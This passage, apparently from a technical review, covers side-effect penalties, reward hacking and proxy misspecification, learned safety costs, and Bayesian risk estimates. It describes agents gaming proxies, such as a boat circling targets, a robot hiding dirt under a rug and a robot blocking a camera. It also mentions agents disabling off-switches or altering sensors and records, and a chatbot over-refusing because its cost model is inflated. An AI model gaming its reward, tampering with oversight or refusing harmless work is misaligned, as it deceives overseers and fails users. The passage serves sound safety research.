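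Comparing every pair of states is impractical outside very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a handful of extra goals instead. Its penalty is

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. Breaking a machine affects every goal that needs the machine, so a few random goals will probably include some that suffer. In one test, five were enough.

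This formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent also has less reason to make useful changes.

### Interfering and undoing

Many of the problems with these penalties come from the baseline. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, which researchers call interference.

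Comparing against the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the penalty counts an intact vase as a side effect. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break. The penalty caused this behaviour, called offsetting, since an agent without a penalty performed almost perfectly.

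Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Never having acted | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing at this step | No | No |

The table is for relative reachability with discounting. In Turner and colleagues' own tests on five small grids, the agent trained with attainable utility preservation and the step-by-step baseline passed all five. The agent trained with relative reachability and the never-acted baseline put the vase back and disabled the off-switch.

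The step-by-step baseline has its own fault, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with a robot that leaves a house to go shopping. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would leave the door open. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

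Closing the door is also offsetting, but people would want the agent to do it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) separate the two cases by purpose, since opening the door was only a means to the task, while rescuing the vase was its goal. An agent would need a causal model of its task to tell the cases apart, and Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved.

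They also give an example in which the problem is how change is measured. A chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste it produces compared with not operating. It may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and injuring a person may have little effect on what a robot can do next.

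Penalising a specific harm avoids some of this. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Among favours set up as traps, penalising harm to that team cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

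### When the default does harm

Doing nothing is seldom safe for a vehicle in motion. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its controller stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing doesn't discourage the car from spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would have to define a similar default for every task.

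In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that a default can end badly. They intend the default to represent what happens anyway, so they don't count its bad results as the agent's side effects. An agent penalized on this basis leaves the customer's sushi on the belt, and would do so even if the fish were poisoned.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar comparison for whole systems. It calls an agent's performance detrimental if people do worse than they would with no agent deployed. Avoiding detrimental performance is a sensible minimum for deploying an agent, but an agent can meet it and still leave people in serious danger if they were already in that danger.

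Designers who use hard braking as the default face the same difficulty. Suppose that when the delivery robot brakes hard, its load slides off and hits someone on 1% of crossings, and that slowing down earlier would prevent this. A robot that brakes hard and drops its load on exactly those crossings has a counterfactual harm of zero, and so does a robot that slows down early and hits nobody. If slowing down early reduces the robot's reward at all, training will favour the robot that drops its load.

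## When the recorded cost departs from the real harm

The figures for routes A and B assume that the delivery robot records every collision. Suppose it can also take route C, where it drives in reverse. The bumper sensor is at the front, so it rarely registers contact at the back. The robot hits someone on 3% of route C trips but records a collision on only 0.05%.

| Option | Reward | Real chance of hitting someone | Recorded chance | Expected penalised reward |
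|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 1% | 1% | 10 − 0.01λ |
| Route B | 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 − 0.001λ |
| Route C | 9 | 3% | 0.05% | 9 − 0.0005λ |
| Stay put | 0 | none | none | 0 |

With no penalty, the robot takes route A. Once λ is above about 105, route C scores higher and the robot switches to it, which triples the real harm. The robot never takes route B, because route C has both a higher reward and a lower recorded cost. Raising λ further reduces the real harm only above 18,000, when the robot stops moving. If the sensor worked in both directions, the robot would not choose route C at any λ.

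A limit on expected cost fails in the same way. If the robot may record at most 0.005 collisions per trip, the best policy takes route A on 47% of trips and route C on 53%. The robot then hits someone on about 2.1% of trips, twice the rate with no limit. Tightening the limit to 0.001 raises the real rate to 2.9%, even though the robot stays within the limit in the engineers' records. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

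### How harm goes unrecorded

The simplest failure is leaving out a kind of harm. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

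Designers may also include a harm but record it wrongly (route C). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that had to grasp an object. It placed itself between the camera and the object, so the model that scored its attempts gave the wrong result. An agent might even alter the sensor or the stored records, which would also corrupt any Bayesian risk estimate based on them.

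Harm can also move to a place or time that nobody measures. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with self-driving cars joining a simulated motorway. The true objective was short journeys with gentle acceleration, but one of the rewards measured speed only near the merge. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on this reward and judged 9 of 16 policies problematic, after leaving out ambiguous cases. They compare this to a city that monitors traffic only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Similarly, if the delivery robot's engineers counted collisions only inside the yard, it could drive slowly there and make up the time on the street outside.

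Finally, a proxy may track harm well until an agent starts to optimise it. Health spending is different, because it is a poorer guide to illness among patients who have trouble getting care even when no agent is optimising it. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Fast traffic normally means short journeys, and small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but kept the stopped car's passengers from continuing their journey.

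Across the study's four simulators, five of nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the true objective, and in four cases the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. A reward can therefore look safe in tests with a weaker agent even though a stronger agent would exploit it.

The results also depend on which objective the researchers call true. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes simulator, the proxy was a patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so Pan and colleagues count them as worse. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same kind of simulation, but only their version is about unrecorded harm to health. They treat health as the true objective and count an agent as worse if it saves money on insulin but harms the patient's health.

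### When a proxy can reverse the ranking

Skalse and colleagues worked out when such failures are possible. They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses the true order. A reward for the attic alone does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

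An omission is therefore sometimes harmless, but only when the agent chooses from a short list of policies. Their main theorem covers agents that can choose any policy, including one that acts at random. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Then a proxy that never reverses the true order must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true objective does, unless the proxy or the true objective gives all policies the same value. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy, or to policies that rarely act at random.

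A cost flag for collisions shows why probabilities matter. Suppose a bruise really counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, but the flag records 1 for either. If every policy led to one certain outcome, the flag would tie bruises with deaths but never rank a death as better. Now compare two policies with uncertain outcomes:

| Policy | Recorded cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kills someone on 1% of trips | 0.01 | 10 |
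| Bruises someone on 5% of trips | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The recorded cost makes the deadly policy look five times safer. Such reversals happen in general because total recorded cost and total real harm are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Unless the two sets of weights rank policies the same way, some change in those frequencies will lower one total and raise the other.

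For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy with no reversals always exists, even if it doesn't match the true objective exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their proof, which excludes some unusual lists of policies. It also extends the theory to agents that have the right reward but learn in an inaccurate simulator. With a large set of policies, reversals are again essentially unavoidable, but in this setting even a finite list doesn't guarantee that they can be prevented. A perfect cost function would therefore not be enough to make a robot safe if it trained in a simulator where people always jump out of the way.

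These theorems prove that a reversal exists, but not that training will produce it. Skalse and colleagues stress this, and add that their definition also counts harmless reversals, where a policy scores badly on the proxy but does a lot of good. They doubt, for example, that an agent would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Marklund and colleagues also note that one can't infer from hackability whether the resulting policy helps or harms people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking inevitable when designers compress a complex aim into a simple proxy, but this is a hypothesis that doesn't follow from these theorems.

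### Leaving out things that people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger result by making stronger assumptions. It models a world in which people value several attributes and more of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's proxy covers only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps improving its proxy score for as long as it can.

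If this process settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent can reduce any such attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise its score.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the four. The best result is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, an agent that maximises only revenue and engagement sets each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

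That loss is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value or is harder to achieve than the last, and some technical requirements are met. Under these conditions, people eventually end up worse off than any given level, whichever attributes the designers include.

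In practice, training ends and many harms have a limit, so the unlimited version is best read as a warning about the direction of change. The first result seems more directly useful in the robot example, because the robot's cost signal leaves out people who fall while dodging it. If passing closer to people saves time, an agent that optimises fully will pass as close as it can without touching them.

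Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to hold everything outside the proxy constant, so that in their model any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Penalties on side effects are meant to do roughly this. The second is to let people revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes they currently care about most. This works if the agent changes the world little between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before anyone intervened, and the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

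### Small average errors in a learned cost

Designers can also train a model to predict rewards or costs from examples. They usually check its average error, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose the engineers train a cost model on 10,000 trips, one of them in reverse. The model is exactly right about forward trips, but it estimates the chance of hitting someone in reverse at 0.05% instead of 3%. Its average error on the data is about 0.000003. An agent that minimises predicted cost will then reverse on every trip, which raises the model's average error to 0.0295, about 10,000 times as large.

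*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this an error-regret mismatch. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. The paper examines which training data guarantee low regret for any learned reward that is accurate enough on average.

If the data include every possible action in every state, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. How small the error must be depends on how often the rarest combination of state and action appears. Realistic tasks have so many states and actions that some combinations must be extremely rare, so reaching the required accuracy may be infeasible.

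They also proved that, for any fixed level of accuracy, if the data rarely include the behaviour of some bad policy, a learned reward can meet the accuracy target and still make that policy optimal. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous questions. Its training data may contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could give such answers a high score with little effect on its average error, and the chatbot could learn to write them.

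Chatbot developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, but a version of the negative result still holds with this penalty. All of these worst-case results show that a bad learned reward can pass the accuracy check, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Route C is dangerous partly because the engineers have never seen the robot drive in reverse. On routes A and B the recorded and real collision rates are identical, so the sensor would look perfect even after years of forward trips. One remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from behaviour for which the proxy is known to work.

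Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee for this. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and measure the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. For a new policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there.

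Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward rises by at least 0.175. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.875, so the true reward may well have fallen. A fairly good proxy is therefore safe to use for small changes in behaviour but not for large ones.

The researchers tested a penalty based on χ² in several simulators. All these scores are for the true reward, and scores closer to zero are better:

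| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with the χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. The penalty prevented this and led to some improvement over the base policy. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers who had only the proxy couldn't choose the strength that way.

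It also matters that χ² counts the situations an agent reaches, while the penalty that chatbot developers use compares only the actions. In the blood-sugar task, an agent may give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each change looks small, but over time the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. With a χ² penalty on actions alone, the true score was −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy.

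If the robot has never driven in reverse, χ² for route C is infinite, so this penalty would rule the route out. But it would also rule out route B if the robot had only taken route A. The method protects people from unfamiliar dangers by making the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including improvements.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Another remedy is to find out how the agent exploits the proxy and penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated robot in a 25-cell grid where four cells contain dirt and one contains a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug.

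The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true objective is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin. Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt and the other always took it to the bin. They scored almost the same on the sensor, 24.0 and 23.9, but the first delivered nothing to the bin and the second delivered 3.6 units on average.

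An agent trained on the sensor score learned to cover dirt. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each of two exploits: covering dirt, and still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The penalty weight λ was 2, so covering a cell raises the sensor score by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, a net loss of 1.

| Result | Sensor score only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
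| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty clearly changed what the robot did, but the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first agent, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough.

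Osei also proved that, in this grid, the total gain in sensor score equals the number of units delivered plus the total cost, because every unit that stops looking dirty must end up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. If a program kept the total cost from exceeding K, deliveries could fall short of the gain in sensor score by at most K. The experiments used the penalty instead of this hard limit.

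The second agent's final run had a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the run still carrying a unit of dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of that exploit. Discounting may have weakened this part of the penalty. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts for less than 1, so picking up dirt can increase the discounted return even if the robot never delivers it. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a final sensor score of 23 means that three cells stopped looking dirty, but the accounting lists a gain of only 2.

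A bigger limitation is that Osei designed the grid and knew both exploits in advance. Designers can penalise only the exploits that somebody has noticed. If this robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor doesn't reach, the recorded cost would be zero and the accounting rule would no longer hold. The delivery robot's engineers could penalise reversing once they learned about route C, but the robot might then turn sideways instead.

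Automatic checks could help engineers notice exploits. Pan and colleagues tested programs that compare a new policy's actions with those of a policy people already trust. They measured the chance that a program would give a randomly chosen bad policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but every program scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

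### Learning the cost from people

People often recognise harm they would not have listed in advance. Designers can therefore ask people to judge an agent's behaviour, then train a cost model on their answers.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, trained chatbots using separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. Developers had often trained one reward model on people's overall preferences between answers, which mixed the two. Safe RLHF instead trained a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harm, then combined them with the Lagrangian method. Researchers have since used its way of learning costs as a baseline for robots and other agents.

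Judging every step of a longer task would take too much time, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) has an evaluator judge whole stretches of behaviour. The evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The method copies that label to every step in the stretch, and treats a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

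This makes the learned cost too high for some harmless steps. Suppose the robot has to pass through a gate just before a busy crossing, and 60% of the stretches that include the gate also include a near miss. The method will mark the gate as unsafe. With enough data, the method can only overestimate the cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within its limit also keeps the true cost within it. But this guarantee assumes that the evaluator's labels are correct. If the evaluator relied on the front bumper sensor, the cost model would also miss harm that the sensor can't detect.

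In 7 of 11 test environments, the method earned at least about 80% of the reward of the best run with a known cost. These results are weak evidence about human judgment, because a script that knew the true cost supplied the feedback. For the driving tasks and the hardest robot tasks, the script also labelled every step, although the method is meant to reduce that burden.

A different approach is to ask which of two trips is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found in March that the usual way of learning from such comparisons underestimates danger. The standard model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers trip 1 as

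1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned costs of the two trips. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit people's choices.

Suppose three trips have true costs of 10, 20 and 90. Learned costs of 10, 20 and 30 would predict people's choices almost as well as the true ones, because they put the trips in the same order. But the true average is 40 and the learned average is 20. If the limit on the average were 25, the agent would appear safe when it was well over it. Such uneven costs are common, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards.

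To correct this, Li, Ruan and Geng also collect a label for whether each trip was safe. The standard method trains the cost of every unsafe trip to be above the limit. Theirs trains it to be above the limit by a fixed margin, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. They compared the methods on robot tasks from the successor to Safety Gym. Each entry gives the reward first and the true cost second:

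| Task (cost limit) | Cost known | Standard comparisons | Comparisons with a margin | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push a box (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

Under the standard method, the cost exceeded the limit on all three tasks, and adding the margin brought it back below. However, the margin is another number to choose. A margin of 0.1 made little difference, 1 worked best, and 2 made the robots too cautious. The method also assumes that people's judgments contain no errors.

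### When the learned cost is too high

The last column of that table shows the opposite error. On the goal task, the robot used less than half of its cost limit and earned a quarter of the reward it could have earned with the true cost. On the button task, its reward was negative. Li, Ruan and Geng attribute this to the cost model marking too many safe steps as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues' own robots did much better on a similar goal task, probably because they had feedback on every step and a looser limit.

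Raising the limit can make up for an inflated cost. Chirra and colleagues tried this on a task where a car drives in circles, and performance improved. But they had no way to calculate how far to raise the limit, and raising it too far would remove the safety guarantee.

A chatbot makes this error when it refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. If the cost model wrongly gives the answer a 2% chance of causing harm, the chatbot scores higher by refusing whenever λ is above 50. As with the parked robot, the recorded cost of refusing is zero, even when the person needed the answer to stay safe.

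Li, Ruan and Geng also tried their method on a small language model, with another language model as the judge. Their method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 79.4%. So its answers were safer without being less helpful overall. But these win rates don't separate needless refusals from other unhelpful answers, so they don't show what share of harmless requests either model refused.

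## Bayesian estimates of the probability of harm

At λ = 50, the chatbot in the last example answers a request only if the estimated probability of harm is below 2%. Its engineers could get the same behaviour by replacing the penalty with a 2% limit. How well the limit works depends on how accurate the estimate is, and Bayesian methods are the usual way to calculate that estimate.

### Thresholds and penalty weights

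Suppose an action has a benefit B and a probability p of doing harm of severity S, measured in the same units. Its expected value is B − pS, so it beats doing nothing only if

p < B/S

For the delivery robot, S is the penalty weight λ. At λ = 1,000, the threshold is 1% for route A, which earns 10, and 0.8% for route B, which earns 8. Route A's risk is exactly 1%, so the robot gains nothing on average by taking it, while route B's risk of 0.1% is well under its threshold.

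An engineer who sets a 1% threshold for route A is therefore treating a collision as 100 times as bad as a delivery is good. Setting λ = 1,000 involves the same value judgement, but the judgement is easier to overlook in the threshold because a 1% limit appears to concern only safety.

A single threshold for every action also ignores the benefits of each action. If the robot carries urgent medicine worth 50, then at λ = 1,000 a risk of up to 5% is acceptable, but a fixed 1% limit would block a delivery with a 2% risk. A threshold also doesn't rank the actions it permits. With a limit of 1.5%, a robot that picks the permitted route with the highest reward takes route A, which has ten times the risk of route B.

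Medicine has a similar rule for patients who may or may not have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain the original version by Pauker and Kassirer. Treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a net harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treating is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which means

p > 1 / (1 + B/H)

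If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and halves a 40% risk of a dangerous clot in those with the disease. A patient who minds bleeding and clots equally should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 10%. For a patient who minds bleeding three times as much as a clot, the threshold is 30%.

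### Averaging over theories

Suppose the engineers want to send the robot down a ramp. They think the ramp is probably dry, but it may be damp, and there is a small chance that somebody has spilled oil on it.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of hitting someone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Damp | 9% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Oil | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The products add up to an averaged harm probability of 0.66%, which statisticians call the posterior predictive probability. This is below a 1% threshold, even though the engineers still take seriously a theory in which the robot hits someone on half its trips.

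For a single trip, 0.66% is the right number to use in the threshold rule if the posteriors are right. But three quarters of it comes from the least likely theory. If the probability of oil were 2% instead of 1%, the average would be 1.16% and the ramp would fail the threshold test. Engineers can rarely judge small probabilities that precisely.

The average also doesn't show how harms cluster. If every trip had a known risk of 0.66%, then 100 trips would have a 49% chance of at least one collision. Under the three theories, that chance is only about 15%, but there is a 1% chance that the ramp is oily, in which case the robot would hit around 50 people if nobody stopped it. The expected number of collisions is 0.66 in both cases.

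Testing is useful on the ramp because the risk is uncertain; if it were known to be 0.66%, tests would not change the estimate. If the engineers put a dummy at the bottom and the robot misses it ten times, the probability of oil falls to nearly zero and the average risk falls to 0.16%. If the robot hits the dummy on the first run, the average risk rises to 38%. Cautious bounds use the plausible theory that gives the highest risk, so they would keep the robot off the ramp until someone had tested it.

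### When nobody has been hurt yet

For serious harm, the data often consist of many trials and no events. With a beta prior whose two parameters are a and b, the estimated probability after x harms in n trials is

(x + a) / (n + a + b)

A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the resulting formula, (x + 1)/(n + 2), as a common choice in safety work, because the plain frequency x/n takes no account of uncertainty about the rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, has a = b = ½ and so puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After 1,000 harm-free trials, the methods give:

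| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain frequency | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.05% |
| Uniform prior | 0.1% |
| Classical 95% upper limit | 0.3% |

The last line comes from the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for drug trials. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases in n patients. The limit is higher mainly because it is an upper bound on the rate rather than an estimate of the rate itself. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 0.3% is also 95%.

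The choice between the two priors can decide what the robot does. At λ = 10,000, the threshold for route B is 0.08%. After 1,000 harm-free trials, a robot with the uniform prior stays parked and one with the Jeffreys prior sets off. A million harm-free trials would lower both estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate would still be twice the Jeffreys prior's. The estimates are closer when harm has been observed. With ten collisions in 1,000 trials, the uniform prior gives 1.10% and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.05%.

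A confident prior can outweigh the data. If the engineers start with a = 1 and b = 9,999, their estimate is 0.01% before any trials and 0.009% after 1,000 trials without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, calls conclusions from few or no failures "seriously sensitive" to the prior. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) makes the same point about robots and proposes asking engineers for only a few facts about the prior instead of a complete curve. This better reflects what they know, but it produces a range of estimates instead of a single number.

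The form of the model also affects the estimate. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* found that, for medical studies with no events in the treated group, one common Bayesian regression gave very narrow intervals close to zero. The intervals were narrow because of how the regression represents a risk of zero, not because of the data.

Another modelling choice is whether to treat failures as independent. The driving framework gives the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and lengthens its braking distance. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and late detection and poor braking each happen 20% of the time in rain and 1% of the time otherwise. Each happens 2.9% of the time overall, so treating them as independent gives a 0.08% chance of both. The correct figure is 0.41%, because both are more likely in rain.

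### Calibration and the actions an agent picks

A risk model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm happens. For example, about 1% of the actions it rates as having a 1% chance of harm should cause harm. A model can be calibrated across all actions without being calibrated on the ones an agent picks.

Suppose a model gives a risk of 1% to each of 1,000 crossings. The true risk is 0.5% on the 900 daytime crossings and 5.5% on the 100 night crossings, which averages 1%, so the model is calibrated. If the yard is faster to cross at night and the robot learns to wait for dark, it will hit someone on 5.5% of its trips. (False confidence, in which a method reliably gives a high probability to something false, is a separate problem.)

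The lowest of several noisy risk estimates tends to be too low, even when all the actions are equally risky, so a robot that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to underestimate that action's risk. The same problem affects agents' estimates of future costs. Suppose the robot has ten actions, each with a true risk of 2%, and estimates each risk with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest estimate then averages about 1.2%. With thirty actions, it would average about 1%.

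Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than they first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an example with three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper reported 0.22.

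*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) stresses that the optimiser expects too much from its decisions, but doesn't necessarily make bad ones. If ten actions are equally risky, any choice is as good as another. But if the robot acts only when the estimated risk is below a threshold, an underestimate can make it act when it shouldn't. With a limit of 1.5%, the robot should reject all ten actions, but there is an 82% chance that at least one passes.

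### What a correct prior repairs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a piece of evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true risks vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, then the adjusted estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When all ten actions have the same risk, τ is zero and every adjusted estimate is 2%. If the true risks instead vary, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the same as the error's, the lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.91%, while the true risk of that action averages 1.46%. Because w is one half, the adjusted estimate for that action also averages 1.46%.

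The bias disappears because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior already uses, so learning which action came out lowest adds no information. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, trace this argument to the statistician Philip Dawid and prove a version of it for online experiments at Meta. They also note that the argument fails if a company tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that the change passed, in which case the company has to correct for the selection. Engineers who repeat a safety test until the robot passes and discard the failures would have the same problem.

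The adjustment can change which action looks safest. With the prior above, an estimate of 1.2% with an error of 1 percentage point rises to 1.84%, while an estimate of 1.4% with an error of 0.1 percentage points rises only to 1.42%.

All this depends on having the right prior. These are the adjusted estimates for the apparently safest of the ten actions, whose true risk averages 1.46%:

| Engineers' prior for the risks | Adjusted estimate |
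|---|---|
| Mean 2%, standard deviation 0.5 points (correct) | 1.46% |
| Mean 1%, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.96% |
| Mean 2%, standard deviation 5 points | 0.92% |
| No adjustment | 0.91% |

A prior that is too optimistic or very vague brings back most of the bias. Engineers might choose a very vague prior to avoid influencing the result.

One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the remedy, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Mudd and colleagues estimate theirs from past experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their work, notes that Bayesian results may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. Meta has thousands of experiments to learn from, but the delivery robot's engineers may have no record of serious injuries.

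### Ensembles and sampled models

Calculating an exact posterior over the parameters of a large neural network is impractical, so reinforcement-learning researchers approximate it. Many agents learn a model of how the state changes after each action and try out plans in that model before acting. Bista warns that an agent searching for the highest predicted return will tend to find plans whose return the model overestimates. An error in the approximate posterior can therefore bring back the optimizer's curse.

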